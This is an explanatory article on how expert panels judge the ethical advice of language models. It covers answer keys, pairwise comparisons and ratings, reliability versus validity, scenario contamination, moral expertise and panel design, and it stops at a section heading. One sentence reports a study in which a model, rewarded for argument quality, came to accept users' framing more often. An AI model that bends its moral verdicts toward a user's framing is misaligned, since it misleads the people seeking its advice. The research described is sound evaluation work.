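# How expert panels judge the ethical advice of AI systems: comparisons, appropriateness ratings and disagreement

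## What it means to have experts judge an AI system's ethical advice

Expert panel evaluation is a way to find out how good an AI system's ethical advice is. The AI systems are large language models (LLMs, or simply models), which produce the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers write a scenario, which is a case that poses an ethical problem, and collect advice on it. Each piece of advice is called a response, whether a model or a person wrote it. A panel of people with relevant training (ethicists, doctors, nurses, clergy) then judges the responses.

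### Who asks models for ethical advice

Many people bring personal dilemmas to models, though it is hard to say how many of these are ethical ones. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations with its model Claude from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000 conversations, and in about 38,000 of those (6%) someone asked what to do in their own life. Health, careers, relationships and personal finance made up 76% of these, which leaves under a quarter for ethics and four other topics combined. These figures probably undercount ethical questions, because Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic. A nurse who asks whether to report a colleague might well fall under careers.

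*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes long exchanges in which users repeatedly asked a model "am I doing the right thing" about their spending, dating or substance use, and replied to its verdicts with "you're right" and "I'll do it". Models seldom refuse to answer such questions. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) gave four models 690 simulated accounts of everyday quarrels and asked who was in the wrong, and none of the models refused. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an outright verdict about 65% of the time, while GPT-4.1 Mini and two Llama models more often commented on the quarrel without blaming anyone.

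There is less evidence that professionals ask AI for ethical advice. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 physicians in early 2026, 81% said they used AI at work, but most often to document care and summarise research, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026*. *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* (Kusterbeck, 2024) reported bioethicists' fear that clinicians would ask an AI tool and skip the hospital's ethics consultation, but that fear doesn't show how often this happens. Professionals do have occasion to seek such advice. In the survey *Cultural Competence and Ethics Among Nurses in Primary Healthcare*, 33.1% of nurses said they met an ethical or legal dilemma monthly and another 28.9% said weekly.

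### The missing answer key

Some ethics questions have an answer key. In *Performance of GPT-4o and Claude in Medical Ethics Scenarios*, Zelenski (2026) tested the models on 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct answer, from exam-preparation banks. GPT-4o got 70% right and Claude Sonnet 4 about 90%. But exam writers need questions that law or professional rules can settle, and Zelenski cautions that nobody has validated these questions as a measure of ethical reasoning.

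Most of the dilemmas people bring are not like that. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) asked five models to answer yes or no to a proposed action in each of 60 medical dilemmas. Llama-3-8B answered yes 16.7% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 44.4%. The study had no reference answers, so it could show that the models differed but not which was right. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) has the same limitation and describes a plan to have clinical ethicists judge the same cases.

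A longer list of reference answers would not obviously fix this. According to the philosophical view called pluralism, several values matter and none reduces to the others, so two people can weigh them differently and reach decisions that *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) calls "distinct yet equally defensible". Researchers turn to a panel when no answer key exists. They prefer experts to laypeople because a good answer can look wrong at first glance. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that someone who reads a dilemma quickly may reject an answer that took long and earnest thought.

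### One study from start to finish

Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, ran a small study with nearly all the usual parts of an expert evaluation. They wrote 44 short hypothetical cases about patient autonomy, each ending in a yes-or-no question. In one, a nine-year-old girl breaks her elbow at school, a teacher takes her to hospital, and the question is whether the surgeon can go ahead with a non-emergency operation. The responses came from ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5, all since replaced. Five physicians from emergency medicine, surgery and radiology answered the same questions without seeing anyone else's answers, and the majority answer on each case became the panel's verdict. Combining several judgements into one result, by majority vote or by averaging, is called aggregation. The study then measured inter-rater agreement, the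 extent to which different judges give the same judgement on the same item, using a statistic called kappa, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Kappa among the physicians was 0.77. ChatGPT matched their majority on 27 of the 44 cases (kappa 0.32), Llama on 26 (0.14) and Gemini on 22 (0). In the elbow case, Gemini answered that the surgeon could operate because surgery was in the girl's interest, and did not account for the need for a parent's consent.

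In a second phase, the researchers reworked their prompts, and the models then matched the majority on 38 to 40 cases. This improvement is somewhat suspect because the researchers kept revising the prompts on the same cases until the number of mismatches stopped falling. The reworded elbow question also asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", which gave the model the point it had missed.

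The study is unusual in that its physicians never read the models' advice. They supplied an answer key, and the researchers checked the models against it. This works for yes-or-no answers, but someone has to read and judge advice that runs to several paragraphs.

### A nurse and her colleague

Some cases leave more room for disagreement. For example, a nurse finds that an exhausted colleague has made a drug error that harmed no one, and he begs her to keep quiet. She asks for advice. Response A is to report the error at once. Response B is to give him a day to report it himself.

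An expert who favours A can start by noting that nobody has noticed any harm to the patient so far. The colleague is still exhausted and may be giving out drugs again tonight. An early report also lets the ward look into why a nurse that tired was handling drugs at all, and it spares her a day of keeping quiet about the error. He has just begged her to hide it, which suggests he may not own up tomorrow.

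An expert who favours B can accept nearly all of that. Since the error hurt nobody, waiting a day may do little harm, and it may let the colleague, who knows best what happened, own his mistake and report it himself. If nurses expect their colleagues to report them within the hour, some will get better at hiding mistakes, which is also bad for patients.

Neither response tells her to keep the secret, so a panel that splits evenly between A and B disagrees about who should report and how soon. The panelists may still all agree that the hospital has to know.

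Both experts draw on kinds of reasoning that nurses use. *Care and justice reasoning in nurses' everyday ethics* concludes that an ethic of care and an ethic of rules and procedures both play essential roles in nurses' daily work. What she owes as a nurse also conflicts with what she owes as a decent colleague. Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, argue that where professional and general ethics conflict, the balance depends on the situation and is partly a subjective choice. More facts, such as whether he is on shift tonight or whether a doctor has checked the patient, would resolve some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it.

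### A preference, a rating or a critique

Researchers can ask experts to compare an AI system's responses or to rate them. In a pairwise comparison, each expert picks the better of two responses. If seven out of ten experts pick response A, the researchers know that most of them prefer it, but not whether either response is good. In an appropriateness rating, each expert scores one response by itself on a fixed scale, such as 1 (inappropriate) to 5 (appropriate). The same ten experts might give both responses a 4 or both a 2, which would be very different findings about the model.

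A critique is an expert's written account of what is right or wrong in a response. It can explain the expert's disapproval, which a numerical rating only records. In the University of Miami's *Putting AI to the Test*, models were asked who should decide for a patient and suggested deferring to the treating physicians or the hospital's ethics committee. The ethicist Kenneth Goodman replied that only a surrogate, a person who stands in for the patient, may decide. He added that if the patient has not named one, the law typically requires the hospital to find one among family and friends.

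Experts can also write a rubric, a list of scoring criteria for what good advice should include or avoid, before they see any response. For the nurse, it might include "tells her to make sure someone checks the patient". Other people can then apply the rubric, and so can an LLM judge, a model that scores other models' responses in place of a person. Ayad and Mitra used an LLM judge to sort responses into verdicts, partial answers and refusals, and its labels matched human labels 87% of the time.

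An expert can prefer one answer to another without rating it higher. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians compared pairs of medical answers and scored each answer from −2 to +2 on several criteria, without knowing who or what had written it (blinding). The study was about clinical safety, but the same design can be used for ethical advice. In 46.0% of about 5,200 comparisons, the preferred answer scored no higher for harmlessness than the rejected one, and for accuracy the figure was 39.0%. Most of these were ties. The preferred answer scored lower in only 4.0% of comparisons for harmlessness and 2.1% for accuracy. So the clinicians rarely chose an answer they thought more dangerous, but they often saw no difference in safety and chose on some other ground.

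### What exactly the expert is judging

An expert might prefer one response to another because it reads better. A response contains a recommendation, the reasoning behind it, and a presentation, which includes its length, warmth, order, and how confident it sounds. An expert who says "A is better" could be referring to any of these.

Suppose one version of Response A tells the nurse to report at once because the patient may need checking and the ward should know that tired staff are making mistakes. Another gives the same recommendation because she could lose her job if this comes out later. If nobody could ever find out, only the first version's reasons would still favour reporting. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), a paper in the journal *Nature*, distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence,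 which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Competence helps to predict what a model will do in the next case. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar likewise object in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests look mainly at whether models match human judgements. Philosophers also helped to build *MoReBench* (2025), which tests the reasoning itself.

Presentation is the hardest of the three to set aside. Christian Terwiesch, who helped run a study comparing GPT-4's advice with a newspaper ethics columnist's, told Scientific American that a persuasive enough adviser can also persuade you that its ethical advice is good. Elhassan and colleagues tried to measure the effect and found that length, clarity and completeness together predicted clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (0.588 against 0.551 on a scale of statistical fit where higher is better).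 Completeness is arguably part of the substance, since leaving out a warning sign makes an answer worse. Still, presentation mattered a lot even to doctors judging medical answers.

Researchers can use instructions to limit how much presentation affects ratings. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) told raters to judge what a proposal would do if carried out, so that cautious wording earned no credit. Those raters were crowdworkers, so the result reflects lay opinion, not expert opinion. Researchers can also ask about different qualities separately. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) had evaluators compare some pairs of answers separately on moral acceptability, feasibility and overall preference. This seems better than telling raters to ignore presentation altogether, because a frightened nurse may not take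 in good advice if it reads like a disciplinary letter, and an expert could fairly count that against it.

### Agreement is not correctness

If a panel's members largely agree, their scores may have high reliability. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses rather than from differences between raters or chance. It is separate from validity, which is whether a score measures what it is said to measure.

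People commonly make the mistake of believing that multiplying always makes a number bigger, and *Discerning What Matters* (2025) uses this error to argue that predicting people's answers is not competence. Suppose five people with this belief marked a pile of arithmetic homework, giving some answers a tick and others a cross, and agreed on every answer. All the variation in their marks would come from the homework, so their reliability would be perfect, even though all five would mark the correct answer 8 × 0.5 = 4 as wrong.

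Models can also agree with one another while disagreeing with experts. In Mugu and colleagues' study, the three models agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.73, almost as closely as the physicians did, but their agreement with the physicians' majority was 0.32 or less. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for the quality of its moral arguments. Its verdicts became steadier under reordering, but it also accepted the user's framing more often and matched the reference moral of a fable less often.

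Reliability still matters, because scores that are mostly due to chance don't measure anything. But ethics has no equivalent of redoing a sum to show that five markers who agree are all wrong. If five ward managers all prefer Response A, they may have seen how delay affects patients, or they may share a manager's liking for prompt paperwork, and their kappa would be the same either way. Asking a panel of staff nurses to compare the same two responses would be one way to start finding out which.

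## Choosing the scenarios and the experts

Staff nurses might judge a model's advice to report a colleague differently from ward managers, and both groups might rate the model higher or lower if they read its advice on another case. A poor choice of cases or experts can therefore spoil a study even if its statistical analysis is sound.

### Where scenarios come from

Many researchers borrow published scenarios. According to the survey of earlier tests in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), some come from moral theories such as utilitarianism, some from the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten rules of common morality, and some from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other users vote on who was in the wrong. Borrowing takes less work than writing new scenarios, and it lets researchers compare their results with earlier ones.

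Other studies use a real case. In *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses* (2025), Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj used a research proposal of about 1,700 words from a group that one of them led. The group wanted to collect make-up videos made by or for young girls on YouTube and TikTok. Two ethicists and two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reviewed the proposal for ethical problems. Because the proposal wasn't invented for the test, the reviewers got relevant and irrelevant details mixed together, as a real adviser would. However, the team kept the proposal private to protect its intellectual property, so outsiders can't rerun the test or check whether all the reviewers missed a problem. Hospital cases raise the same difficulty because of patient confidentiality.

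*MoReBench* takes some of its cases from the ethics literature, debate competitions and collections of ethics news stories. Its makers turned these into dilemmas for a model to advise on or act in, and generated longer versions with extra complications to make the choice harder.

A model can also write the scenarios from scratch. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (August 2026) used GPT-4.1 to write its 208 cases. For each case, the model was given a disease, the gene behind it, the usual age of onset, a list of symptoms and two values to set against each other. It then wrote four or five sentences ending in a choice between two actions. In one case, a 35-year-old woman who is losing the ability to walk asks for an experimental gene therapy that has helped some patients and badly harmed nearly as many. Her doctors can go ahead (Choice A) or recommend against it (Choice B).

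This method produces hundreds of scenarios with a fixed pattern, which helps with statistics. But the researchers acknowledge that the scenarios may reflect GPT-4.1's assumptions about what a dilemma is. GPT-4.1 was also one of the eleven models they tested. And because the instructions called for two irreconcilable options, the scenarios leave no room for finding a third, as good advisers often do. A real ethics committee, for example, might ask how soon better data on the therapy will arrive.

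### When the model has already read the case

Researchers call a test contaminated if its material appears in a model's training data. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a simple check. One problem in a well-known set of maths questions contains the words "Jerica is twice Louis' age." If a model is given only "Jerica is" and completes the sentence exactly, it has very probably seen the question.

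That check catches only word-for-word copies. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also counts paraphrases, translations and later discussions of a test question as contamination, because a blog post or a teacher's handout can reword a problem but keep its structure.

In ethics, published discussions of a scenario probably matter more than copies of it. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg made famous the case of Heinz, who can't afford the only drug that would save his dying wife because the druggist charges ten times what it costs to make. Writers have debated the case in textbooks for decades. Where a leaked maths question gives away one number, these discussions contain nearly every consideration that anyone has thought worth raising on either side, and a model that repeats them will look to a panel like a careful adviser.

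Forum posts have the same problem, and they come with a verdict attached. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) tried to get round it by having GPT-4o-mini retell posts from r/AmITheAsshole without the forum's jargon and layout. The same model was then asked three times whether each retelling seemed to come from the forum, and only the 7.2% that it never flagged were kept. The model could flag a retelling without having memorised the post, because a quarrel over a wedding guest list sounds like r/AmITheAsshole to anyone who has spent time there. It may also have seen some of the posts that passed. The filter also selects the dilemmas that are least typical of what people bring to the forum.

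### What a tidy text gives away

New scenarios can still be too easy if the writer leaves out the irrelevant details. For example, a scenario might read, "An exhausted nurse has made a drug error that harmed no one, and he begs his colleague to keep quiet." Nearly every word is something an ethicist would want to know, so an adviser doesn't have to pick out the relevant facts.

A version closer to what the colleague would see might read: "It is ten past four in the morning and the lift is out of order again. The patient in bed 6 is asleep with the television on. His chart says 5 mg, but the empty vials in the tray add up to 10. Marek, on his fourth night in a row, is eating crisps at the desk. 'Don't write that up, will you?' he says." The reader has to work out that there was an error, connect it with Marek's four nights of work, and ignore irrelevant details such as the lift.

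*Discerning What Matters* calls the first kind of text pre-highlighted and describes how writers produce it. They keep only the details whose moral importance is obvious, cut vivid but irrelevant ones, choose loaded verbs such as "steal" or "lie", and end with a question that signals a dilemma. Readers also assume, as they do in conversation, that writers mention things for a reason, so whatever remains in the text looks important.

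Irrelevant details make a scenario take longer to read, and whoever adds them has to decide in advance that they are irrelevant. An ethicist might well think the sleeping patient matters, for example, because someone should check whether he is only asleep.

### Twelve published scenarios and twelve new ones

Daniel Kilov and four colleagues in Australia tested six models on both kinds of text. They published their results in 2025 and presented them in 2026 at the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The models were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3, all since replaced.

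For the first experiment, Kilov and colleagues took 12 scenarios, including the Heinz dilemma, from four published sources. Each model had to name up to five morally relevant features of the scenario, divide 100 points among them by importance, say why each one mattered, recommend an action, and say what further information would help. Twenty-two lay people from Prolific, a website that supplies paid study participants, did the same for three scenarios each. The researchers then picked the best lay answer to each scenario.

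A separate group of 590 lay people each compared five pairs of answers, choosing the better answer in each pair on each of the five tasks. The researchers called both writers "participants" in the questions, which didn't reveal that one might be a model. Six models and the lay writers make 21 possible pairs, and the researchers planned for eight judgements of each pair on each of the 12 scenarios, or 2,016 comparisons in total.

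The second experiment used 12 new scenarios. The researchers chose 30 stories from an unpublished collection of 351 and had GPT-4o rewrite them without morally loaded language. An independent expert in moral philosophy then selected the best 12. In one of these, a cat-rescue volunteer named Ethan visits the home of a family that wants to adopt a cat. The weather is warm, a train goes by, and dogs bark. The three children are thin, their clothes have holes, and they try to hug him, but the text never mentions neglect. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable, and his boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw.

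This time 12 professional philosophers also wrote answers, again for three scenarios each, and the researchers again picked the best answer for each scenario. The eight groups of answers made 28 pairs and 2,688 planned comparisons. The judges were a new group of 586 lay people and included none of the philosophers who wrote answers.

The table gives the models' scores wherever they differed from the lay writers' by more than chance would explain. The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, which turns wins and losses in paired comparisons into positions on one scale, with the lay writers at 0.

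| Task | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting morally relevant features | GPT-4o +0.33, o1 +0.24, DeepSeek +0.17, Claude +0.14 | Claude −0.35, Gemini −0.21, DeepSeek −0.14 |
| Weighing them | GPT-4o +0.28, o1 +0.25, Claude +0.18 | Claude −0.34, Gemini −0.17 |
| Giving reasons | GPT-4o +0.18 | none |
| Reaching a clear conclusion | Llama +0.20 | none |
| Naming missing information | DeepSeek +0.22, Llama +0.20, GPT-4o +0.17, Gemini +0.16 | Gemini ahead |

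Every model matched or beat the lay writers on every task in the published scenarios, but three of the six did worse than the lay writers at identifying what mattered in the new ones. The differences are modest. A score of +0.33 means that GPT-4o's answer would beat the lay answer about 58% of the time, and −0.35 means that Claude's would win about 41% of the time.

The judges also agreed with one another only modestly more than they would have by chance. In both experiments, an average of about 73% of those who saw the same pair sided with the majority, which Kilov and colleagues showed to be above chance. If eight people chose by tossing coins, the average majority would be about 64%.

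Kilov and colleagues attribute the models' lower scores to the loss of both familiar material and highlighting, but their design can't separate the two because the new scenarios were unfamiliar, cluttered and more neutrally worded. The lay writers and judges had also changed, and most of the judges now lived in Britain instead of North America. If the second group of lay writers was better, every model's score would drop even if no model did worse. A better test would be to give the same judges tidy and cluttered versions of the same unpublished cases. I think clutter is the more likely cause, since scores fell for spotting and weighing features but not for giving reasons or reaching conclusions. That is a guess based on a pattern in twelve scenarios.

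Kilov and colleagues printed all the new scenarios in an appendix, so they are new only to models whose training data ended before the paper appeared.

### The philosophers' draw with lay writers

The judges rated the philosophers' answers no better than the lay writers' on any of the five tasks. The philosophers' best score, for reaching a clear conclusion, was +0.10, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Kilov and colleagues had predicted that the philosophers would do better.

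This result is weak evidence that training in moral philosophy doesn't improve advice. It rests on 12 answers by nine philosophers, and the way the researchers chose those answers tends to hide a difference between the groups. For each scenario, they had about five lay answers to choose from but only three from philosophers. Suppose that one lay writer in three can write an excellent answer, and two philosophers in three can. The chance of finding at least one excellent answer is then 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%, among five lay answers, and 1 − (1/3)³, or 96%, among three by philosophers. The gap between the groups shrinks from 33 percentage points to about 9 before the judges see any answers.

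The same selection affects the models' results, because each model's first answer was compared with the best of several lay answers. The models' wins on the published scenarios are therefore somewhat more impressive than the table suggests, and their losses on the new ones count less against them, because they lost to the best of about five people.

The choice of judges may also have affected the results. Philosophers might value a distinction that lay judges find fussy. But most people who ask for ethical advice are lay people, so it is useful to know if they see no advantage in a philosopher's answer. The lay judges could recognize some differences in quality, since they distinguished Claude's answers from the lay writers'. The study doesn't show how philosophers would have ranked the same answers, which would require a panel of philosophers.

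### Knowing the field and knowing how to argue

An expert on a panel can contribute knowledge of a field (what the law requires, what people in the job normally do, and what tends to happen afterwards) and skill in ethical argument. In the case of the nine-year-old with the broken elbow, Gemini overlooked the need for a parent's consent. A surgeon would notice that at once, but a moral philosopher who had never worked in a hospital might not. In the case of the nurse and her colleague, a ward sister knows whether a day's delay breaks the hospital's rules, while a philosopher is better placed to notice that "because you could lose your job" is a selfish reason for the ethical conclusion that she should report.

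Many experts have both philosophical training and practical experience. Both ethicists in the study of the make-up proposal had philosophy PhDs. One had worked for more than ten years in the ethics of clinical trials, and the other was a professor with more than five years on institutional ethics committees. Hey and colleagues found that the clinical-trials ethicist raised five issues and the professor ten, with only three in common. The clinical-trials ethicist asked whether the project counted as research on human subjects, which is a regulator's question. The professor worried about distress to the research team and the energy that AI tools use. All ten reports from the two models (five each) raised the three shared issues, but none raised the human-subjects question or the energy use. With only two ethicists, we can't tell whether their backgrounds caused the difference. But the study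 would have missed seven issues if it had hired only the clinical-trials ethicist, and two if it had hired only the professor.

Some field knowledge is also hard to put into words. *Rethinking Moral Expertise* (Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley, 2014) bases its account of expertise on this kind of tacit knowledge. If that account is right, a nurse with twenty years on the ward might reliably pick the better response but struggle to explain in writing what is wrong with the worse one, and a study that collects only written critiques would underrate her.

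### The dispute over moral expertise

Few people doubt that someone can be an expert on consent law, but it is much more controversial whether anyone can be an expert on right and wrong. For part of the twentieth century, leading moral philosophers denied that they had such expertise. C. D. Broad wrote that it was "no part of the professional business of moral philosophers" to tell people what they ought to do. Singer (2024) recalled this view in a lecture at Oxford on how much moral philosophy has changed since.

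Peter Singer had attacked that view in *Moral Experts* (1972). His argument starts from cases where values conflict. If a rich man overpays me, for example, I might wonder whether to tell him or give the money to famine relief. Wanting to do right doesn't settle this. I have to gather information and combine it with my moral views, while watching for bias in my own favour, and none of this is easy. Someone who knows the concepts and arguments, and has plenty of time to gather facts and think, should reach a well-founded conclusion more often than someone without that knowledge or time, so moral expertise seems possible.

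Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, rejects several popular reasons for doubting that moral philosophers are moral experts, including how much they disagree. His own reason is that modern moral theories ultimately rest on common-sense morality, the precepts that ordinary people already know and live by, so philosophers can't claim special access to them. Archard grants that philosophers may be uniquely able to develop a full set of moral judgements, but he thinks respect for autonomy and democracy should make them reluctant to have others defer to them.

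Gordon (2014) replied in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!* that the argument from common sense fails. In *Our Epistemic Superiors in Moral Matters*, Lohmar argues that people are more reliable on a moral question after they have prepared to answer it, so moral philosophers, who have prepared far more, should be more reliable still.

I find Singer and Lohmar more convincing on whether expertise is possible, since people can be better or worse at building on Archard's foundation. Arithmetic rests on counting, which nearly everyone can do, and there are still experts in arithmetic. But Singer and Lohmar attribute expertise partly to conditions that a panel study may not provide. Singer's expert has ample time and can look things up. Even a well-trained panellist has neither advantage if she gets five sentences about a stranger and has forty more scenarios to judge.

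Archard's worry about deference also applies less to a panel than to a government committee, because nobody has to obey a panellist's rating. If a philosopher says that a response contradicts itself, readers can check, but they can't check a bare "4 out of 5" in the same way and have to trust the expert.

### Philosophers and the trolley problem

If philosophers are better at moral judgement, their verdicts should at least depend less on things that don't matter, such as the order in which they read two cases. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested this with cases that most philosophers know well, including two versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to shove a heavy man into its path. Most people accept diverting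 the boxcar and reject pushing the man, but people who read Push first tend to judge Switch more harshly.

Philosophers shifted about as much as other people did. The order of the cases even affected which principles they endorsed afterwards. The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect, which would explain why Push is worse than Switch. In his own account of the experiment, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel reports that 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, against 46% of those who saw Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases worked in the same direction, the gap grew to 70% against 28%. Among those with a PhD and a specialism or competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

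The two researchers then tried to remove the effect. For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to think about how they would respond to other versions of the case. They took about twice as long to answer, but the order affected them just as much. Across all participants, the average rating of Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, on a scale where 7 is extremely bad. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two cases as equally bad or good when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. The shift was smaller among the other philosophers, from 42% to 52%, though the difference between the two groups could be due to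 chance.

Unlike in 2012, the order made no clear difference to how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect (59% against 62%). So there is strong evidence that order affects philosophers' verdicts on cases, but only weak evidence that it affects which principles they endorse.

Wording mattered even more than order. Participants chose between a safe programme, certain to save some of the people in danger, and a gamble that might save all of them or none. Among philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the text described the outcomes as deaths, and 32% did when it described the same outcomes as lives saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later tested five such effects on moral philosophers and lay people, and this one influenced both groups. Another wording change clearly influenced only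 the lay people, but Horvath and Wiegmann concede that this apparent advantage for the philosophers wouldn't survive a correction for having run five tests.

Researchers can use these findings to guard against the effects of order and wording. The findings don't show that philosophers judge worse than anyone else, and trolley cases are very different from a nurse asking what to do about a colleague. Order effects are easy to deal with, because they largely cancel out in the average if every panellist gets the scenarios in a different random order. Wording is harder, because the whole panel normally reads the same text. If a scenario mentions deaths where it could have mentioned survivors, it will push most of the experts the same way, and the result will look like agreement.

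### Finding the panel

Researchers often recruit experts they already know. Kilov and colleagues found their 12 philosophers through their own professional networks and wanted specialists in analytic moral philosophy, the style that dominates English-speaking departments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman instead emailed addresses from university websites, which gave them a far larger and more varied group, though its members were still volunteers. Acquaintances of the researchers may be more conscientious than strangers, but they're also more likely to have had the same teachers, and they may agree because they learned to argue in the same way.

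Job titles don't settle who is an expert, either. *MoReBench* sought people with a PhD relating to moral philosophy "or equivalent experience", and about 19 of its 53 experts had a bachelor's or master's degree plus professional experience. That seems reasonable to me, since a hospital ethicist with a master's may know more about consent than a professor of metaethics does. But it means "a panel of 53 experts" could describe very different groups.

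Chance also has a large effect on the results of small panels. If a share p of a panel of n experts prefers one response, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is roughly how far it would typically differ from the true share in the profession. When seven out of ten experts prefer Response A, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/10), or about 14 percentage points. When 70 out of 100 do, it is under 5. Ten experts with no preference, each tossing a coin, would split 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. The formula assumes that the researchers drew their experts at random from the whole profession, which they do not do when they recruit through friends.

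More experts per scenario won't make up for too few scenarios. A hundred ethicists who all read about the same nurse can show what ethicists think of that piece of advice, but not how the model would handle a forged reference or a dying parent. Expert time is expensive, so researchers have to trade the number of experts per scenario against the number of scenarios. The twelve scenarios in Kilov and colleagues' experiments are not many.

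### Simulated experts

A cheaper option is to have a model play the expert. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, a simulated clinician checked whether each draft scenario made medical sense, and a simulated bioethicist checked whether it was a real dilemma with no obvious answer. Either could send a draft back to be started again. An LLM judge then scored the remaining scenarios from 0 to 10, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 7. Six people with medical or biomedical backgrounds then reviewed these scenarios and could edit or remove any that were implausible or one-sided. The simulated experts did not judge the tested models' answers. The researchers list the simulation as a limitation of their study.

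The human check makes it unlikely that many of the scenarios make no medical sense, but it was less suited to catching problems with the set as a whole. The study's main finding is that all eleven models favoured justice over other values such as autonomy, and it also found that models lean towards justice when a committee makes the decision. However, in the analysis of who was deciding, 324 of the 357 responses to justice cases came from scenarios with a committee in charge, so the choice of scenarios may account for part of the preference for justice. Working ethicists might have missed this too, though they would have brought experience of cases in which a doctor or a parent has to think about fairness without a committee.

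*OMIT the Action* (2026) describes a panel of simulated philosophers that its researchers used while building their scenarios. Each of the five personas represents one moral philosophy and must answer yes or no, without hedging. The utilitarian, modelled on Jeremy Bentham, may not give duties, virtues, relationships or contracts as a primary reason. Researchers can use a panel like this to find out quickly whether the theories disagree about a scenario. However, real utilitarians sometimes keep a promise because they made it, and a real panellist can say that the question is badly put.

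## Asking experts to choose between two responses

Experts can compare two responses fairly quickly because they only have to keep two in mind at a time. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) gives this reason for comparing arguments in pairs instead of ranking a whole set. But researchers have to settle several details beforehand, and some of them can change which response wins.

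### Pairs and order

Four models make six possible pairs, and n models make n(n − 1)/2, so as a study adds models, its experts soon lack the time to compare every pair. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, compared 28 models, which make 378 pairs. Their software kept a running estimate of each model's strength and gave people the pairs whose outcome was hardest to predict. Another option is to compare only a sample of the pairs. The 1,271 arguments in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* came with 13,952 comparisons, out of about 807,000 possible.

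Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025), in *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, compared each model only with a reference model, GPT-3.5, which cuts the number of pairs to n − 1 for n models. The other models are never compared directly, so to find out whether model A beats model B, researchers have to subtract one comparison with GPT-3.5 from another. This combines the errors of both comparisons and makes the result about 1.4 times as uncertain as a direct comparison with the same number of judgements per pair.

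The order in which experts read the responses can also affect their choice. Suppose two responses are equally good and experts pick whichever they read first 60% of the time. If the AI's response always comes first, it will win 60% of the comparisons. If the order is random for each expert, it will win about half. Chen, Wen and Zulkernine had their LLM judge compare each pair of summaries in both orders, and counted a win only if the same summary won twice. They randomised the order for people instead, because a human expert would remember the pair.

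Shuffling the responses also makes it harder for an expert to learn which model wrote each one. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, the physicians who judged the responses worked for the organisation that ran the test, and the researchers shuffled the responses partly to keep the physicians from memorising each model's style.

### The wording of the question

Experts may choose differently depending on whether they are asked which response is more useful, more ethical or better reasoned. Both versions of the advice to report at once get the error reported, so an expert might find them equally useful but still think the one that mentions the patient is much better reasoned than the one about the nurse's job.

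There is some evidence that the preferred response can change with the question asked. In *SurveyLens* (2026), experts compared automatically generated survey articles on their outline, content and references. An expert who preferred one article's outline also preferred its content 69% of the time, but its references only 58% of the time. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of AI-written short stories and answered six questions about each pair. Stories by DeepSeek-R1 beat stories by DeepSeek-V3 in 61% of judgements about which provoked more emotion but only 39% about which was more engaging, so the winning model depended on the question.

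The overall question ("Which is better?") lets each expert decide which quality to judge, so a lawyer and a hospital chaplain who both pick Response A may have judged the responses on different qualities.

### Ties, strength and reasons

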